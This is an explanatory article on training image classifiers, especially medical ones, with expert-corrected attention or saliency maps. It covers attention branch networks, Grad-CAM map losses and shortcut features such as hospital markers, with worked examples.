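# Correcting a neural network's attention or saliency maps with expert knowledge

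## Attention maps, saliency maps and the idea of correcting them

Correcting a neural network's attention or saliency map means training an image classifier with both the right label for an image and a drawing of where in the image the evidence for that label lies. Suppose a network that sorts photographs of the retina into healthy and diseased labels a diseased eye healthy, and a heat map laid over the photograph suggests that the output depended mostly on ordinary tissue. An ophthalmologist erases the heat there and paints it over some small haemorrhages instead. Training then continues, with a penalty for any difference between the network's map and the ophthalmologist's. This is meant to make the network's output depend on haemorrhages, so that it classifies this eye correctly and also does better on photographs that no ophthalmologist has marked.

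Mitsuhara, Fukui and colleagues (2019), in *Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map*, corrected a network's attention maps using a public collection of 81 diseased and 120 healthy retinal photographs. The network's maps highlighted healthy tissue around the lesions before the correction and the lesions themselves afterwards. No ophthalmologist redrew the maps. The researchers built the corrected maps from lesion outlines that came with the dataset, and many later studies also use existing outlines or boxes instead of new drawings.

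### From feature maps to a heat map

The classifiers in most of this work are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter slides across the image, or across the output of the previous layer, and responds wherever the pattern it learned in training appears. In an early layer that pattern might be an edge, and in a late one something more like an eye or a wheel. A filter's responses at every position form a grid of numbers called a feature map. The late layers produce hundreds of these maps, all of them coarse. A 14-by-14 grid over a photograph 224 pixels wide has cells 16 pixels across, which can be larger than a small lesion.

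Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed how to turn these grids into a heat map for one class, a technique they named class activation mapping. It needs a network with a simple ending. The network pools each feature map into a single number, multiplies that number by a learned weight for the class, and adds up the results to get the class score. Write $A_k(p)$ for the value of feature map $k$ at position $p$, and $w_k$ for that map's weight for the class in question. Leaving out constants, the score is

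$$\text{score}=\sum_k w_k\Big(\sum_p A_k(p)\Big)=\sum_p\Big(\sum_k w_k\,A_k(p)\Big).$$

The two sides differ only in the order of addition. The bracket on the right is one cell of the heat map, so the map divides the class score exactly among positions. However, the method restricts the network's design. When Zhou and colleagues rebuilt standard networks to fit this restriction, most lost one to two percentage points of classification accuracy.

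Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removes the restriction by taking the weights from gradients, so the network doesn't have to be rebuilt or retrained. For each feature map, it computes how much the class score would change if each value in the map rose slightly, and uses the average as the weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part.

Grad-CAM gives only a fairly rough estimate of how much each part of an image matters to the output. Selvaraju and colleagues compared it with a more direct measurement, covering patches of an image one at a time and recording how far the class score moved. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 would mean that they ordered the patches identically. That was higher than for class activation mapping (0.208), but still low enough that a map can highlight places that matter little to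 the output.

### Maps inside the prediction and maps made afterwards

Grad-CAM computes a saliency map from a prediction the network has already made, so editing the map doesn't change that prediction. An attention map is part of the calculation that produces the prediction, and editing it can change the result. In *Attention Branch Network* (Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2018), a side branch produces one grid of weights, and the network multiplies its feature maps by those weights before it classifies the image. Mitsuhara and colleagues give the example of a photograph containing a Dalmatian and a football. The network's attention map highlighted the ball, and the output was "soccer ball". When they moved the highlight to the dog by hand and reran the last part of the network, the output became "Dalmatian".

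Researchers use these terms loosely. Fukui and colleagues, for instance, use "attention map" for the output of Grad-CAM as well as for their own maps. The difference matters because an expert who redraws an attention map can immediately change the network's answer for that image, while redrawing a saliency map has no effect until someone adds the redrawn map to the training objective and retrains the network.

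### Shortcuts, fine-tuning and test data

The main reason to want any of this is that networks learn shortcuts: features that predict the label in the training data and fail elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, documented one in detail with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. That alone is worth a great deal. Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at their lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.)

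A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. To check that the difference in pneumonia rates affected these scores, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in those rates. Making pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other raised the score on new images from the training hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

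Heat maps seem like a natural tool against shortcuts, since some shortcuts appear in a specific part of the image. Zech and colleagues used class activation mapping to find which parts of an X-ray revealed the hospital it came from, and these included the marker that labels the patient's left or right side. *Ensuring medical AI safety* also lists rulers, scanner watermarks, and sticking plasters that appear mostly beside benign skin lesions. An expert who sees a plaster highlighted on the map can remove the highlight.

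Other shortcuts are not so conveniently located. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, used an image generator to add a single disease to normal chest X-rays and found that this also shifted current classifiers' scores for other diseases. Even in the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for every finding tested by 20 to 58 percentile points. The false cue in that case is real pathology, and it may lie inside the region that a radiologist would mark for another disease. Age and sex are even harder to remove from a map because their traces can be spread over the whole image.

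Developers usually correct a network's maps by fine-tuning it, which means continuing to train a network that has already learned something. Medical classifiers have often been fine-tuned once already, because developers start with a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled everyday photographs, and then train it on X-rays or retinal images. Correcting the maps adds another round of fine-tuning, so part of any improvement may come from the extra training alone.

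Whether a network has improved depends on which images are used to test it. Researchers normally split a dataset into training data, used to set the network's parameters; validation data, used to make choices such as when to stop training or how heavily to penalise a wrong map; and test data, used only at the end to measure the result. Zech and colleagues used 70% of their data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and kept all of a patient's X-rays in one part. But a test set from the same source as the training data contains the same shortcuts, so a network that relies on them will score well on it. To expose the shortcuts, researchers need data with a distribution shift, a systematic difference from the training data, such as X-rays from another hospital.

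### Where the idea came from

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) supplied the slogan and the argument for this kind of correction in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Earlier researchers had asked annotators to mark the evidence behind a label, for text in 2007 and for images in 2011, but mostly with simpler classifiers or methods specific to text. Ross and colleagues penalised a neural network for being sensitive to inputs that an annotator had marked as irrelevant. In one test, they added a shortcut to a standard set of handwritten digits by placing a small grey square in a corner of each image. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. Penalising sensitivity to the squares restored test accuracy to about 96%, the same network's accuracy on clean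 digits.

Their reasoning assumes that the explanation faithfully describes how the model behaves, a condition that later papers tend to omit. If it does, forcing the explanation to match expert knowledge should correct the model's behaviour too. The grey squares were also an unusually easy target, because they were a single shortcut and the researchers had placed them and knew where they were.

Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, collected human attention maps on a larger scale through an online game, ClickMe. Players painted over the parts of a photograph that best identified the object while a network tried to recognise it from the painted parts alone. Each round lasted at most seven seconds. The game drew 1,235 players and yielded 472,946 maps on 196,499 images. In a separate experiment with 120 people, accuracy at telling animals from non-animals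 reached its maximum when people saw only the most-painted 6% of an image's pixels, so the maps captured useful evidence.

Linsley and colleagues then trained a network's attention to match the maps. The share of wrong first guesses on held-out images fell from 53.9% to 49.3%. But the players were members of the public naming everyday objects, and they painted images whether or not the network did poorly on them.

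In 2019, Mitsuhara and colleagues at Chubu University in Japan turned this into correction in the strict sense. They collected the training images that an attention branch network had misclassified, had people edit the network's attention maps for those images, and fine-tuned the network to produce maps closer to the edited ones. They preferred this design to Linsley's partly because Linsley's network computes a separate attention grid for every feature channel, which is too many for a person to edit, while the attention branch network has a single grid. For everyday photographs, 43 people edited 30,917 maps with a mouse.

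Later work introduced interactive tools. *Efficient Human-in-the-loop System for Guiding DNNs Attention* (2022) describes a tool that selects informative images and requires the user only to click on right or wrong regions, because dense annotation takes a lot of work. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes DeepFuse, which lets users select images with unreasonable maps, redraw the boundaries and fine-tune the network on the result.

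### Three claims that need separate evidence

Papers on these methods often conflate three results, any of which can be false while another is true: the network's map now agrees with the expert's, the network's predictions are more accurate, and the network now relies on the right evidence.

Agreement between a network's maps and expert annotations is the easiest result to get, because the training objective rewards it directly. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained four networks on chest X-rays with a penalty on Grad-CAM heat outside radiologists' boxes. The share of heat inside the boxes rose from between 5% and 14% before training with the penalty to between 40% and 63% afterwards. This shows little more than that the penalty moved the heat as intended, since Grad-CAM was used both in the penalty and to measure the result.

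Accuracy changed much less in the same experiment. The four networks' F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are lowered by both missed findings and false alarms, changed by between −0.014 and +0.037. Faruqui and Dubey trained each version only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

A map can highlight the right object even when the network's prediction is badly wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that a network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" still highlighted the correct animals. Grad-CAM produces a map for whichever class the user chooses, even one to which the network assigns almost no probability.

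A classifier can also improve while its saliency maps agree less with expert annotations. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays where the viewing angle predicted the disease, then tested them on X-rays where that correlation was reversed. One training method raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 but reduced the overlap between the network's saliency maps and the radiologists' boxes.

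The claim that a network relies on particular regions of an image matters most to a hospital and is the hardest to establish. A map cannot establish it, because the map may be wrong about what the network used. The direct test is to change the image and see whether the output changes. If the network relies on the haemorrhages and not on the hospital's marker, covering the haemorrhages should remove the "diseased" output, and painting out the marker should change nothing. Faruqui and Dubey state explicitly that their better-aligned maps do not establish that the networks' outputs depend on the marked regions.

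The case for correcting attention maps is stronger than for saliency maps because attention maps take part in the prediction. But correcting them may not remove a shortcut. In the version that Fukui and colleagues adopted, the network multiplies each feature by one plus the map's weight. A cell with a weight of zero therefore passes its features on unchanged, so a shortcut there can still reach the classifier.

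## Retraining an attention branch network on corrected maps

Fukui and colleagues build an attention branch network (ABN) by cutting an existing image classifier in two and adding a side branch, called the attention branch, at the cut. The classifier is a standard design such as ResNet, a family of convolutional networks with their layers grouped into blocks. The layers before the cut form the feature extractor, which turns an image into a stack of feature maps. The layers after the cut form the perception branch, which turns those feature maps into the final class probabilities. The attention branch takes the same feature maps and produces the single grid of weights that a person can edit.

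### How the network makes its map and uses it

The attention branch is itself a small classifier. Its class layer produces one grid per class (1,000 for ImageNet), and the average of each grid gives the score for that class. Class activation mapping is similar but takes its weights from the final layer of a trained network. An ABN needs a map at every step of training, so Fukui and colleagues replaced that final layer with a convolution that outputs the class grids directly. Another convolution, with one weight per class, merges the grids into one. A sigmoid function then converts each value to one between 0 and 1, producing the attention map.

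Because of the merging, the map doesn't belong to any one class. Fukui and colleagues show a photograph of a seat belt and an Australian terrier in which the map highlights both. An editor can see where the weights are high, but not which class each highlight supports.

A single map also works only for tasks with one label per image. Fukui and colleagues gave each attribute its own map when they used a collection of face photographs with 40 attributes each, such as "arched eyebrows" or "wearing earring". A chest X-ray network that reports a dozen findings would presumably need a dozen maps, and a radiologist would have to correct them one at a time.

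Fukui and colleagues tried two ways of applying the map to the features. Write $g_c(x)$ for feature map number $c$ of image $x$, and $M(x)$ for the attention map. The perception branch receives either

$$g'_c(x)=M(x)\cdot g_c(x)\qquad\text{or}\qquad g'_c(x)=(1+M(x))\cdot g_c(x),$$

where the multiplication runs cell by cell. The difference is greatest where $M$ is zero. Under $g\cdot M$ the features in that cell disappear, and the perception branch gets nothing from it. Under $g\cdot(1+M)$ they pass through at their original strength. Where $M$ is 1, $g\cdot M$ leaves the features as they were and $g\cdot(1+M)$ doubles them. So a map can only turn features down under $g\cdot M$, and only turn them up under $g\cdot(1+M)$.

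The choice between $g\cdot M$ and $g\cdot(1+M)$ makes little difference to ordinary accuracy. Fukui and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-100, a standard set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, using ResNets of five depths. Both were more accurate than the plain ResNet at all five depths, and $g\cdot(1+M)$ was more accurate than $g\cdot M$ at four. In the deepest network the error rates were 22.8% for $g\cdot(1+M)$, 23.3% for $g\cdot M$ and 24.1% without a map. They made $g\cdot(1+M)$ their default, though they used $g\cdot M$ for the faces.

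The choice matters a good deal when correcting a map, and papers differ on it. *Interpretable and Reliable Oral Cancer Classifier with Attention Mechanism* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses $g\cdot M$ on photographs of the mouth. Mitsuhara and colleagues don't say which form they used. *Learning from AI* (Hattori, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from Mitsuhara's university, uses $g\cdot(1+M')$ on retinal photographs, where $M'$ is the edited map.

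A healthy retina has no lesions, so a corrected map built from lesion outlines would be zero everywhere. Under $g\cdot M$, this map would set every feature to zero, while under $g\cdot(1+M)$ the perception branch would still receive them all. Song and colleagues avoided this problem because their specialists had outlined normal and benign tissue as well as suspicious lesions, so the editors had something to highlight in a healthy mouth.

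Both forms also apply one weight to all the feature maps at a given cell, so the attention map can't strengthen one kind of evidence there without strengthening the rest. If a haemorrhage and a camera artefact fall in the same cell, the map scales the features of both by the same factor.

### Editing a map without retraining

Before retraining, Mitsuhara and colleagues checked that editing the map could change the network's output. They took 1,000 ImageNet validation images that a 152-layer ABN had misclassified, edited each map by hand and reran the perception branch. Some maps highlighted the wrong object, as with the Dalmatian and the football. Others covered only part of the right object, and the editor extended them to cover all of it.

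The edits corrected 168 of the 1,000 predictions. The other 832 stayed wrong even after a person had marked the right place on the map. Either the network's features couldn't identify the object wherever the map was weighted, or multiplying them by the map had too little effect to change the prediction. So when a prediction is wrong and its map is misplaced, the map isn't necessarily the cause.

Song and colleagues did only this kind of editing. In one of their examples, the ABN gave a lesion a 0.520 probability of being suspicious, which rose to 0.790 after an expert completed the highlight. But the edit changes no parameters, so the network will process the next patient's photograph exactly as before. Editing also requires someone who has already found the lesion and may not need the network's opinion.

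### The retraining procedure

Retraining is meant to make the correction carry over to images that nobody edits. The procedure of Mitsuhara and colleagues for ImageNet runs as follows:

1. Train an ABN in the ordinary way, on images and their labels.
2. Run it on the training images again, and collect the ones it misclassifies along with their attention maps, each a grid of 14 by 14 cells.
3. Enlarge each map to 224 by 224 pixels, lay it over the photograph, have a person edit it, and shrink the result back to 14 by 14.
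4. Continue training the attention branch and the perception branch with an added penalty for any difference between the network's map and the edited one. Leave the feature extractor as it is.

Shrinking the map in step 3 loses detail, because the network receives only 196 numbers however carefully a person traces the edge of a lesion. *Towards Better Guided Attention and Human Knowledge Insertion* (2022) describes a multi-scale ABN that produces finer maps.

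Users of the editing tool drag the mouse to add or remove highlight, and the tool shows the network's top three classes as they work. This lets them keep adjusting the highlight until the right class appears. The finished map may then record what made this network produce the right answer, which may differ from what the user would have marked on the photograph alone.

The procedure also involves more training than the term "fine-tuning" may suggest. In one version of the paper, Mitsuhara and colleagues fine-tune on ImageNet for 90 passes through the training images, with a starting learning rate of 0.1. Fukui and colleagues used the same number of passes and the same starting rate to train the ABN in the first place, so the two branches get a second full course of training.

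### The training objective

For each training image $x_i$ that has a corrected map, fine-tuning minimises

$$L(x_i)=L_{att}(x_i)+L_{per}(x_i)+\gamma\,\lVert M'(x_i)-M(x_i)\rVert_2 .$$

$L_{att}$ and $L_{per}$ are the cross-entropy classification losses of the attention branch and the perception branch. Each is the negative logarithm of the probability that the branch assigns to the correct class. A branch that assigns it 90% has a loss of about 0.1, and one that assigns it 10% has a loss of about 2.3. Fukui and colleagues use these two terms as the objective for ordinary ABN training.

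The last term is the map loss. $M(x_i)$ is the network's current map, which changes during training, and $M'(x_i)$ is the corrected map, which stays fixed. The double bars with the subscript 2 stand for the ordinary distance between the two grids, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching cells. The researchers choose $\gamma$ (gamma), a positive number that sets the weight of the map loss. Hattori and colleagues use the same objective but write $\lambda$ for this number.

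The scaling is necessary because, as Mitsuhara and colleagues note, the map loss is usually larger than the classification losses. If all 196 cells are off by 0.5, the distance is $0.5\times\sqrt{196}=7$, about three times the loss of a branch that assigns the correct class a probability of only 10%. Without scaling, the network would mostly learn to copy the drawing, and the label would have little effect.

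The perception branch doesn't help produce the map, so the map loss can't change it directly. It learns only from its own classification error, on features that the changing map has reweighted. All three terms affect the attention branch, and they can conflict. For example, if a ruler beside a skin lesion predicts the label in the training data, but a dermatologist has erased the ruler from the map, the map loss pushes the weights on the ruler down. $L_{per}$ may push them up, because the ruler still helps predict the label. Which effect is stronger depends on $\gamma$.

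Mitsuhara and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1.0 for the retinal photographs, 0.1 for birds, and values from 0.1 down to 0.00001 for ImageNet. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a network on the 100 ImageNet classes it handled worst, tried five values of $\gamma$, and got the lowest error with 0.00001. Two 14-by-14 grids with values between 0 and 1 can be at most 14 apart, so with that setting the map loss never exceeds 0.00014. A term that small can hardly have moved the maps, so the corrected maps probably contributed very little to any change in accuracy from the fine-tuning.

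The clearer ImageNet maps in the same version of the paper come from a network fine-tuned with $\gamma=0.01$, a value a thousand times larger. A reader who sees these maps beside the lowest error rate could easily, but wrongly, assume that one network produced both.

### A worked example

In a toy image with one feature map and four cells, the top-left cell contains a hospital's marker and the bottom-left cell a haemorrhage. The features $g$ are stronger at the marker (4) than at the haemorrhage (3), and the network's map $M$ puts most of its weight on the marker. An expert corrects the map to $M'$ by erasing the marker's weight, highlighting the haemorrhage fully and leaving the other two cells unchanged.

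| Cell | $g$ | $M$ | $M'$ | $g\cdot(1+M)$ | $g\cdot(1+M')$ | $g\cdot M$ | $g\cdot M'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (marker) | 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 7.6 | 4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Top right | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bottom left (haemorrhage) | 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 3.6 | 6 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The maps differ by 0.9 at the marker and 0.8 at the haemorrhage, so the distance between them is $\sqrt{0.9^2+0.8^2}=\sqrt{1.45}\approx1.20$. With $\gamma=0.1$, the map loss adds 0.12 to the objective. Training reduces this loss by lowering the network's attention to the marker and raising its attention to the haemorrhage.

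Suppose training succeeds and the network now produces $M'$. (It can only come close, because a sigmoid never reaches exactly 0 or 1.) Under $g\cdot(1+M)$, the strongest cell used to be the marker, at 7.6 against 3.6 for the haemorrhage. Now it is the haemorrhage, at 6 against 4 for the marker. The marker keeps its original value in $g$, whereas under $g\cdot M$ it would have dropped to zero.

The form $g\cdot(1+M)$ also limits what a correction can do, because it multiplies each feature by a number between 1 and 2. If the features at one cell are more than twice as strong as those at another, no map can reverse their order. If the marker's feature had been 10 instead of 4, the perfect corrected map would still have left it stronger, at 10 against 6.

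A larger feature doesn't necessarily have more effect on the final prediction, because the perception branch applies its own filters afterwards. Fine-tuning also changes those filters, and they could in principle learn to stop responding to the marker, but the map loss doesn't train them to do so. If the marker still predicts the label in the training images, minimizing $L_{per}$ favors filters that keep responding to it.

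### Where the corrected maps came from

Mitsuhara and colleagues used three different kinds of human knowledge in their experiments. For ImageNet, 43 people edited maps with the mouse tool, and they needed no special training to recognise objects such as airships and terriers. They edited about 719 maps each on average, all from the 100 classes with the lowest accuracy. That covered roughly a quarter of the training images in those classes, given that an ImageNet class has about 1,280 on average.

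The bird maps came from an online game called Bubbles, which Deng, Krause and Li (2013) introduced in *Fine-Grained Crowdsourcing for Fine-Grained Recognition*. Players had to identify the category of a heavily blurred picture. They could reveal full detail inside circular regions but lost points for each circle, so they had a reason to reveal only the most useful regions. For two similar birds, those might be the bill or a patch of colour on the wing.

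Mitsuhara and colleagues turned the circles into maps by kernel density estimation, which puts a smooth bump on the image for every circle that any player opened and adds up the bumps. The map is highest where many circles overlap. They then rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1. The maps mark the details that separate one species from another rather than the whole bird. In the examples they show, the uncorrected ABN highlighted the entire body, and the fine-tuned one highlighted smaller regions such as the head.

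The lesion outlines for the retinal photographs came with the dataset, the Indian Diabetic Retinopathy Image Dataset (IDRiD). According to IDRiD's *Data* page, experts marked the lesions pixel by pixel on photographs of 4,288 by 2,848 pixels. This is the most expert of the three sources, but the network could use only part of the outlines' precision. In one version of the experiment, Mitsuhara and colleagues reduced the photographs to 360 by 360 pixels, so each new pixel covered the width of about 12 original ones.

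Only the ImageNet maps fit the usual description of the method, in which a person edits the network's map by hand on images that the network got wrong. The bird circles and retinal outlines existed before the ABN, so the people who made them had not seen its maps and did not know where it failed. The same annotations would be the targets for any other network. Every bird training image already had circles, so Mitsuhara and colleagues ranked the images by the network's confidence and started with the lowest. The bird and retinal experiments are better evidence about training on annotated regions than about experts responding to a network's mistakes.

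Existing annotations were an obvious choice because manual editing is slow. Iwayoshi, Mitsuhara and colleagues automated the editing in *Attention Mining Branch for Optimizing Attention Map* (2021), citing the labour and time it takes. Their method removes the highlighted cells from the feature maps, runs the classifier on what remains, and penalises any probability the classifier still gives to the correct class. If the object is still recognisable, the highlight must have missed part of it. On the bird images, this method achieved about a third of the accuracy gain that Mitsuhara and colleagues got with the game's circles.

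The automatic version, however, contains no expert knowledge beyond the label, so it can favour shortcuts. If the network recognises a disease by a ruler in the picture, removing the ruler lowers the predicted probability of that disease. The penalty would then be lower for a map that highlights the ruler.

*Learning to Look* (2025) takes its target maps from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. Given a short description such as "a photo of a digit", the model marks the matching part of each image without manual annotation. The target can exclude a ruler because it depends on the description, not on what helps the classifier. Its accuracy depends on how well the model matches the description to the image, which is probably more reliable for digits than for small retinal haemorrhages.

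### What freezing the feature extractor implies

Mitsuhara and colleagues update only the two branches during fine-tuning, so the feature extractor produces the same feature maps for a given image before and after the correction. Fine-tuning can reweight those features and change how the perception branch combines them, but it can't make the extractor produce new ones.

Retraining the early layers on a few dozen corrected images could easily overwrite what a network learned from a much larger set, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) gives this as its reason for restricting training in a similar experiment. The researchers trained the attention of a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and computes how strongly each patch should draw on the others, towards maps of where people's eyes rested on 10,000 photographs. They updated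 only the layers that compute attention, about a third of all parameters, and used a frozen copy of the original network as a reference to preserve what it had learned. Those layers occur in all 12 blocks of the transformer, so features can still change in every block, whereas everything before the cut in the ABN stays unchanged.

This limits what an expert can teach the network. Suppose the extractor responds in the same way to a tiny haemorrhage and a harmless speck of pigment. An ophthalmologist can highlight the haemorrhage and erase the speck, but the extractor's output is the same for both, so no setting of the later layers can tell them apart. For the retinal photographs, Mitsuhara and colleagues used a network with fewer channels than usual to prevent overfitting on so few images, which left it fewer features to reweight.

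Shortcuts can survive in the frozen features too. A cell in a late layer responds to an area of the image much larger than its own square, because each layer of filters combines neighbouring cells from the layer before. A hospital's marker in one corner therefore leaves traces in the surrounding cells, which remain when an expert erases the marker's own cell from the map.

The limit matters most on new images, for which no expert supplies a map. The attention branch then has to compute the map from the frozen features alone. If those features don't distinguish haemorrhages from harmless dark spots, the branch may still fit the corrected maps of a small training set by memorising them, and then highlight the wrong spots on a new patient's retina.

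## Correcting maps in networks without an attention branch

Most image classifiers have no attention branch, so an expert has no map inside the prediction to edit. A saliency map can still guide training, because it is calculated from the image and the network's parameters, and changing the parameters changes the map. Researchers can add a penalty for a poor saliency map to the ordinary objective and let training look for parameters that reduce both terms:

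$$L=L_{cls}+\alpha L_{map}.$$

$L_{cls}$ is the classification loss, $L_{map}$ is the map loss, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the map loss. The network keeps the same design and needs no annotations to classify images after training.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2018) corrected Grad-CAM maps in an early paper, *Tell Me Where to Look*. At every training step, they computed a map for each class in the image and penalised its squared difference from an outline of the object. Only 1% to 10% of their labels were outlines. One motivating example was a "boat" classifier that relies on water and so fails on a boat out of water.

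### Why a loss on Grad-CAM needs second derivatives

Write $s_c$ for the network's score for class $c$, $A_k(p)$ for feature map $k$ at position $p$, and $N$ for the number of positions. Grad-CAM computes a weight for each feature map and then the heat map $H_c$:

$$w_k^c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_p\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_k(p)},\qquad H_c(p)=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k^c\,A_k(p)\Big).$$

To reduce a loss on $H_c$, training has to know how the map changes with each parameter $\theta$. Wherever the map is above zero, the product rule gives

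$$\frac{\partial H_c(p)}{\partial\theta}=\sum_k\Big(w_k^c\,\frac{\partial A_k(p)}{\partial\theta}+A_k(p)\,\frac{\partial w_k^c}{\partial\theta}\Big).$$

The first term is a first derivative that describes how the features change. The second contains the derivative of $w_k^c$, which is a second derivative of the score because $w_k^c$ is already a first derivative.

A network with one feature and one position shows what this term does. Suppose the feature $A$ is 3 and the score is $vA^2$, where $v$ is a parameter of a later layer and equals 1. The Grad-CAM weight is $2vA=6$, and the map's value is $6\times3=18$, or $2vA^2$ in general. The map increases at a rate of $4vA=12$ with $A$ and $2A^2=18$ with $v$. If the software treats the weight as a fixed 6, these rates become 6 and 0. The map loss then doesn't directly train the later layer, even though the map depends on it.

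The usual way to include the second term is double backpropagation. As *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains, the software records the backward pass that produces the gradients, then runs a second backward pass through the recorded calculation. This avoids building the full table of second derivatives, which would be impossibly large for a modern network.

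*Interpretations are useful* (2019) reports that even the simplest penalties on gradients more than double the memory needed for training and require every component of the network to be twice differentiable. Its own method penalises a different kind of saliency, contextual decomposition, which separates the contribution of a chosen region from that of everything else during the forward pass. This takes only a little more memory than ordinary training.

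In their October 2026 study of chest X-rays, Faruqui and Dubey kept the second-derivative path for one of their four networks, the convolutional EfficientNet-B1. For the other three, all transformers, they treated the Grad-CAM weights as constants when computing the gradient of the map loss. They still recalculated the weights for each image, and the classification loss still trained the whole network.

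The exact path is easy to include in EfficientNet-B1. That network ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, as class activation mapping requires, so its Grad-CAM weights are the last layer's weights divided by $N$. In the two plain vision transformers, Faruqui and Dubey took the map from the image patches entering the last block, so the Grad-CAM weights depend on everything that block does. Holding them constant therefore discards more of the gradient than it does in EfficientNet-B1. How much this matters is unknown, because they didn't train any one network both with the exact path and with the weights held constant.

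In an ABN, the map loss trains only the branch that produces the map, whereas a loss on Grad-CAM acts on the layers that produce the prediction. In *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022) give this as a reason to prefer Grad-CAM, arguing that a separate branch weakens the link between the map and the prediction. But Grad-CAM only estimates what the network relied on, so training can improve the map without changing what the network relies on.

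*A light-weight method to foster the (Grad)CAM interpretability and explainability* (2020) makes Grad-CAM maps smaller and sharper without expert annotations of where they should be. It adds a penalty on the map's entropy, a measure of how spread out the map is.

### Match the region, overlap it or stay inside it

The strictest map losses compare the whole map with the expert's drawing. Gao and colleagues do this in GRADIA, which they tested on photographs of men and women. Some of their network's maps highlighted bicycles or tennis rackets instead of the person, and an annotator drew a mask over the parts that should count. GRADIA rescales the Grad-CAM map to run from 0 to 1 and adds up its absolute differences from the mask. Gao and colleagues also considered squared differences, but found absolute ones less sensitive to careless drawing, particularly along the edges of the mask.

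GRADIA sets the balance between map and label separately for three kinds of image. For each kind, the loss is

$$a\,L_{pred}+(1-a)\,L_{map},$$

with its own value of $a$ between 0 and 1. If the network gave the right answer but the map highlighted a bicycle, Gao and colleagues suggest an $a$ below 0.5, so that the map counts for more. The other two kinds are wrong answers with a reasonable map and wrong answers with an unreasonable one. The ordinary prediction loss on the original training images comes on top. In a test with ten training images per class, the exact balance made little difference to the AUC as long as the map loss had some weight.

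Kadir, Nunnari and Sonntag (2023), in *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback*, fine-tune a network so that its Grad-CAM map overlaps with a binary mask. They first threshold the map to black and white because, they argue, a dermatologist can flip pixels more easily than repaint shades of grey. They then measure its overlap with the mask using the Jaccard index (intersection over union). No dermatologist took part in the study; they simulated the feedback with existing masks of five skin features, such as streaks and globules, merged into one region per image.

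Faruqui and Dubey require only that the saliency stay inside the expert region. A radiologist's box is a rectangle around a finding that is rarely rectangular, so it also contains normal tissue. A network that has to fill the box would learn to spread its evidence over that tissue. Their October study keeps only map values of at least 0.5, after rescaling, and penalises the share of them outside the box. If $G(p)$ is the retained saliency and $R(p)$ is 1 inside the expert region and 0 outside, the penalty is

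$$\ell=1-\frac{\sum_p G(p)\,R(p)}{\sum_p G(p)}.$$

If the retained saliency is 0.9 inside the region and 0.6 outside, the total is 1.5 and the penalty is $1-0.9/1.5=0.4$.

The table compares the three losses on a map with four cells. The radiologist's box covers two cells, one with the lesion and one with normal tissue. The numbers don't include the rescaling, which would turn 0.9 into 1 and 0.6 into 0.67 in the first row and leave the 0.4 unchanged.

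| Map: lesion, normal tissue in box, two cells outside | Absolute difference | One minus Jaccard index (threshold 0.5) | Share outside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0, 0.6, 0 | 1.7 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

A doctor would want the second map, since it highlights only the lesion. Only the outside-share penalty reaches its minimum on this map. The other two losses fall further when the normal tissue in the box is highlighted too. An exact outline of the lesion would largely remove this problem, and a stricter loss would then make more sense.

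The outside-share penalty has the opposite weakness, because it is also zero for a map that highlights only the normal tissue in the box or covers only one of three boxes. In Faruqui and Dubey's study, the share of boxes that the map reached at all didn't always rise with the share of saliency inside them.

### The trouble with a hard threshold

Taken literally, the loss in Kadir and colleagues' method provides no usable gradient for training because it relies on a hard threshold. The threshold turns both 0.6 and 0.61 into 1, so a small change in the map leaves the black-and-white version and the loss unchanged, and the gradient is zero. At the threshold itself, the value jumps and the gradient doesn't exist.

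Yet when they trained on the map loss alone, the network's behaviour changed, so their code must have passed some gradient that the formulas leave out, though they don't say how. Their algorithm also takes the Grad-CAM weights from a temporary copy of the network, which it discards after each batch. As written, this holds the weights constant for the network being trained, much as Faruqui and Dubey do for transformers.

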